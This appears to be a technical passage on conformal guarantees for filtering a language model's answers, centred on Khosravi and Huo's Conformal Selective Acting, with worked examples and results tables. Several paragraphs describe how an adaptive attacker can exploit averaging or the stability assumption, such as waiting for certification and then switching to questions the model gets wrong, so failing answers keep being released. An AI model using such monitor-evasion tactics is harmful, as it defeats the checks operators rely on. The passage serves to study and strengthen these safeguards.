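A program can reach a target miss rate of exactly 10% without learning anything, by listing every possible answer in nine rounds out of ten and no answer in the tenth. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, make this objection to long-run averages in general, because the averages don't show that the predictions are informative, or that they are reliable at any particular time.

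An attacker can concentrate the misses in a period it chooses. With the settings above, suppose the attacker lets the method succeed for 1,800 rounds, which raises the level from 0.1 to 1. It can then cause about 220 misses in a row before the level falls below 0. The overall miss rate is 10.9%, which looks fine despite the run of misses.

Some limitation of this kind is unavoidable because, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025), the usual guarantee for a single prediction is impossible for arbitrary sequences. Researchers therefore use averages instead. Bounds over shorter periods need assumptions about how the data change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes several assumptions that Gibbs and Candès had needed, such as knowing the size of the change in advance. Its bound on local coverage still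 requires the probability of coverage to vary smoothly with the working level.

Keeping the average miss rate too close to its target also makes individual predictions worse. If a perfect forecaster's predictions each had exactly a 10% chance of missing, the number of misses over a million independent rounds would typically differ from 100,000 by about 300 through luck alone. The update above never allows a difference of more than 181, so it has to compensate for luck by making some intervals too wide and others too narrow.

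Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, calculate when enforcing long-run coverage increases the error on i.i.d. data. They require the average miss rate to be within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of the target on every sequence, and measure how far each prediction's true chance of missing is from the target when the data are i.i.d. The smallest total error that any method can guarantee over $T$ rounds grows like $T^{\max\{1/2,\,\beta\}}$. Learning from i.i.d. data already produces an error of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the requirement doesn't worsen the rate when $\beta$ is at most one half. Updates with a constant step size correspond to $\beta = 1$, where the error grows fastest, in proportion to $T$. Gui and colleagues achieve the best rate by using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when it is about to break the long-run requirement.

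For the chatbot, another weakness of the average is that it includes conversations in which the company blocked the reply. Suppose the company blocks all but 200 of 100,000 replies, and each of those 200 reveals an address. The limit of 201 failures still holds, even though every released reply was a failure. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) raises a similar question about prediction sets that a program reports only at selected times.

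### Conformal Selective Acting

In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) give a method for limiting the failure rate among released answers. Their example is a hospital that runs its own language model, keeps training it during use, and has agreed that no more than 5% of released answers will fail an automatic check for problems such as wrong doses or missing citations. The method is most useful when the check's result arrives only after release, because an operator who could run the check first would withhold every answer that failed.

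Each answer gets a score, with low scores for answers in which the model is more confident. In the experiments, the score came from asking the model the same question several times and seeing how often the answers agreed. The method considers 15 possible thresholds. For each threshold $q$, a gambler bets that fewer than a share $\alpha$ of the answers with scores up to $q$ fail the check. An answer above the threshold leaves that gambler's wealth unchanged. For the others, the wealth changes by the factor

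$$1+\lambda\alpha \text{ after a pass,} \qquad 1-\lambda(1-\alpha) \text{ after a failure,}$$

where the bet $\lambda$ depends only on earlier results. This is the earlier bet against a minimum failure rate, here $\alpha$, so the wealth is an e-process.

A threshold becomes *certified* when its gambler has at least 600 dollars, a requirement that limits the total error probability across all 15 gamblers to 2.5%. The system releases answers with scores at or below the highest certified threshold and withholds the rest. If no threshold is certified, it releases nothing. The automatic check also runs on withheld answers, since otherwise the higher thresholds could never become certified.

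Strict limits take much longer to certify. With $\alpha = 20\%$, the betting rule Khosravi and Huo use needs about 106 passes in a row to turn one dollar into 600. With $\alpha = 5\%$, it needs about 2,300, although the largest bet they allow would need only 247. In their experiments, they let the gamblers start betting early, on calibration data, before the system was in use.

### The stability condition

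As before, a gambler who grows rich has shown only that the failure rate was below $\alpha$ in at least one round, but the system keeps using the threshold in later rounds. Khosravi and Huo therefore assume that once a threshold is safe, it stays safe. If higher thresholds also never have lower failure rates, they prove that, with high probability, the share of failures among the $N$ answers released so far exceeds $\alpha$ by at most order $1/\sqrt{N}$, up to a slowly growing logarithmic factor, at all times simultaneously. The theorem doesn't give values for its constants, so an operator can't use it to calculate a limit on that share after, say, 1,000 answers.

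An adaptive attacker can violate the stability condition. Suppose the failure limit is 20%, and the attacker asks easy questions until the system has released 1,000 answers with 100 failures. The attacker then switches to questions on which the model is confidently wrong half the time. After 500 more answers, 350 of the 1,500 have failed, or 23%. The basic version of the method never withdraws a certificate, so the system would keep releasing answers.

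A second version discards all certificates at scheduled times and starts again, which takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds each time. It relies on the same condition within each period, except that the highest safe threshold may fall by one step of the grid. An attacker who waits for certification and then changes its questions can still cause a larger drop. The head start from calibration data has the same weakness, since evidence from before release applies to later use only if safe thresholds stay safe.

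### Results with and without a change in the data

Khosravi and Huo first replayed answers to eight sets of medical, scientific, financial, legal and mathematical questions. They set various limits on the share of failures among released answers, and none of the 480 replays exceeded its limit. The replays reused the same eight sets of answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 480 independent tests.

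The main comparison used a different limit for each set, between 5% and 25%, chosen so that at least one competing method with a fixed threshold released some answers. The system released 53% of answers on average. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model failed 31.5% of the time. With a limit of 20%, the system released 39% of the model's answers, and 11.4% of those failed. The hospital's limit of 5% was used in this comparison only for school mathematics, where the model failed only 5% of the time even without a filter.

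In five more experiments, the model kept training between rounds and produced 10,300 new answers. The method stayed within limits of 15% to 40% in all 100 replays and released at least half of the answers. The researchers extended these streams by shuffling the answers, which mixed early and late ones and made this a weaker test of gradual change.

The hardest tests rearranged the questions in 16 ways according to the model's confidence, with ten replays of each.

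| Method | Replays that exceeded the limit, out of 160 | Arrangements with no answers released, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting | 0 | 9 |
| Fixed threshold from calibration data (conformal risk control) | 36 | 9 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 135 | 0 |
| Release every answer | 160 | 0 |

The table shows that Khosravi and Huo's method released no answers in 9 of the 16 arrangements, although they claim it is the only one of ten methods that both kept to the limit and released answers in every test. Refusing to answer is a safe response to a change in the data, but it leaves only seven arrangements that tested whether released answers stay within the limit. The order of the questions also didn't depend on the system's decisions, so none of these experiments included an attacker who waits for a certificate.

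The automatic check can run on only a random share $\pi$ of the answers. The e-processes remain valid, and certification takes up to $1/\pi$ times as long on average. The same random checks can bound the failures among released answers without the stability condition. Suppose the hospital has released 10,000 answers, checked each with probability 10%, and found 20 failures. The audit formula with $\lambda = 0.5$, chosen beforehand, gives an upper bound of 323 failures, or 3.2% of the released answers. The hospital can be 95% confident that its failure rate so far is within its 5% limit, even if someone changed their questions halfway through.
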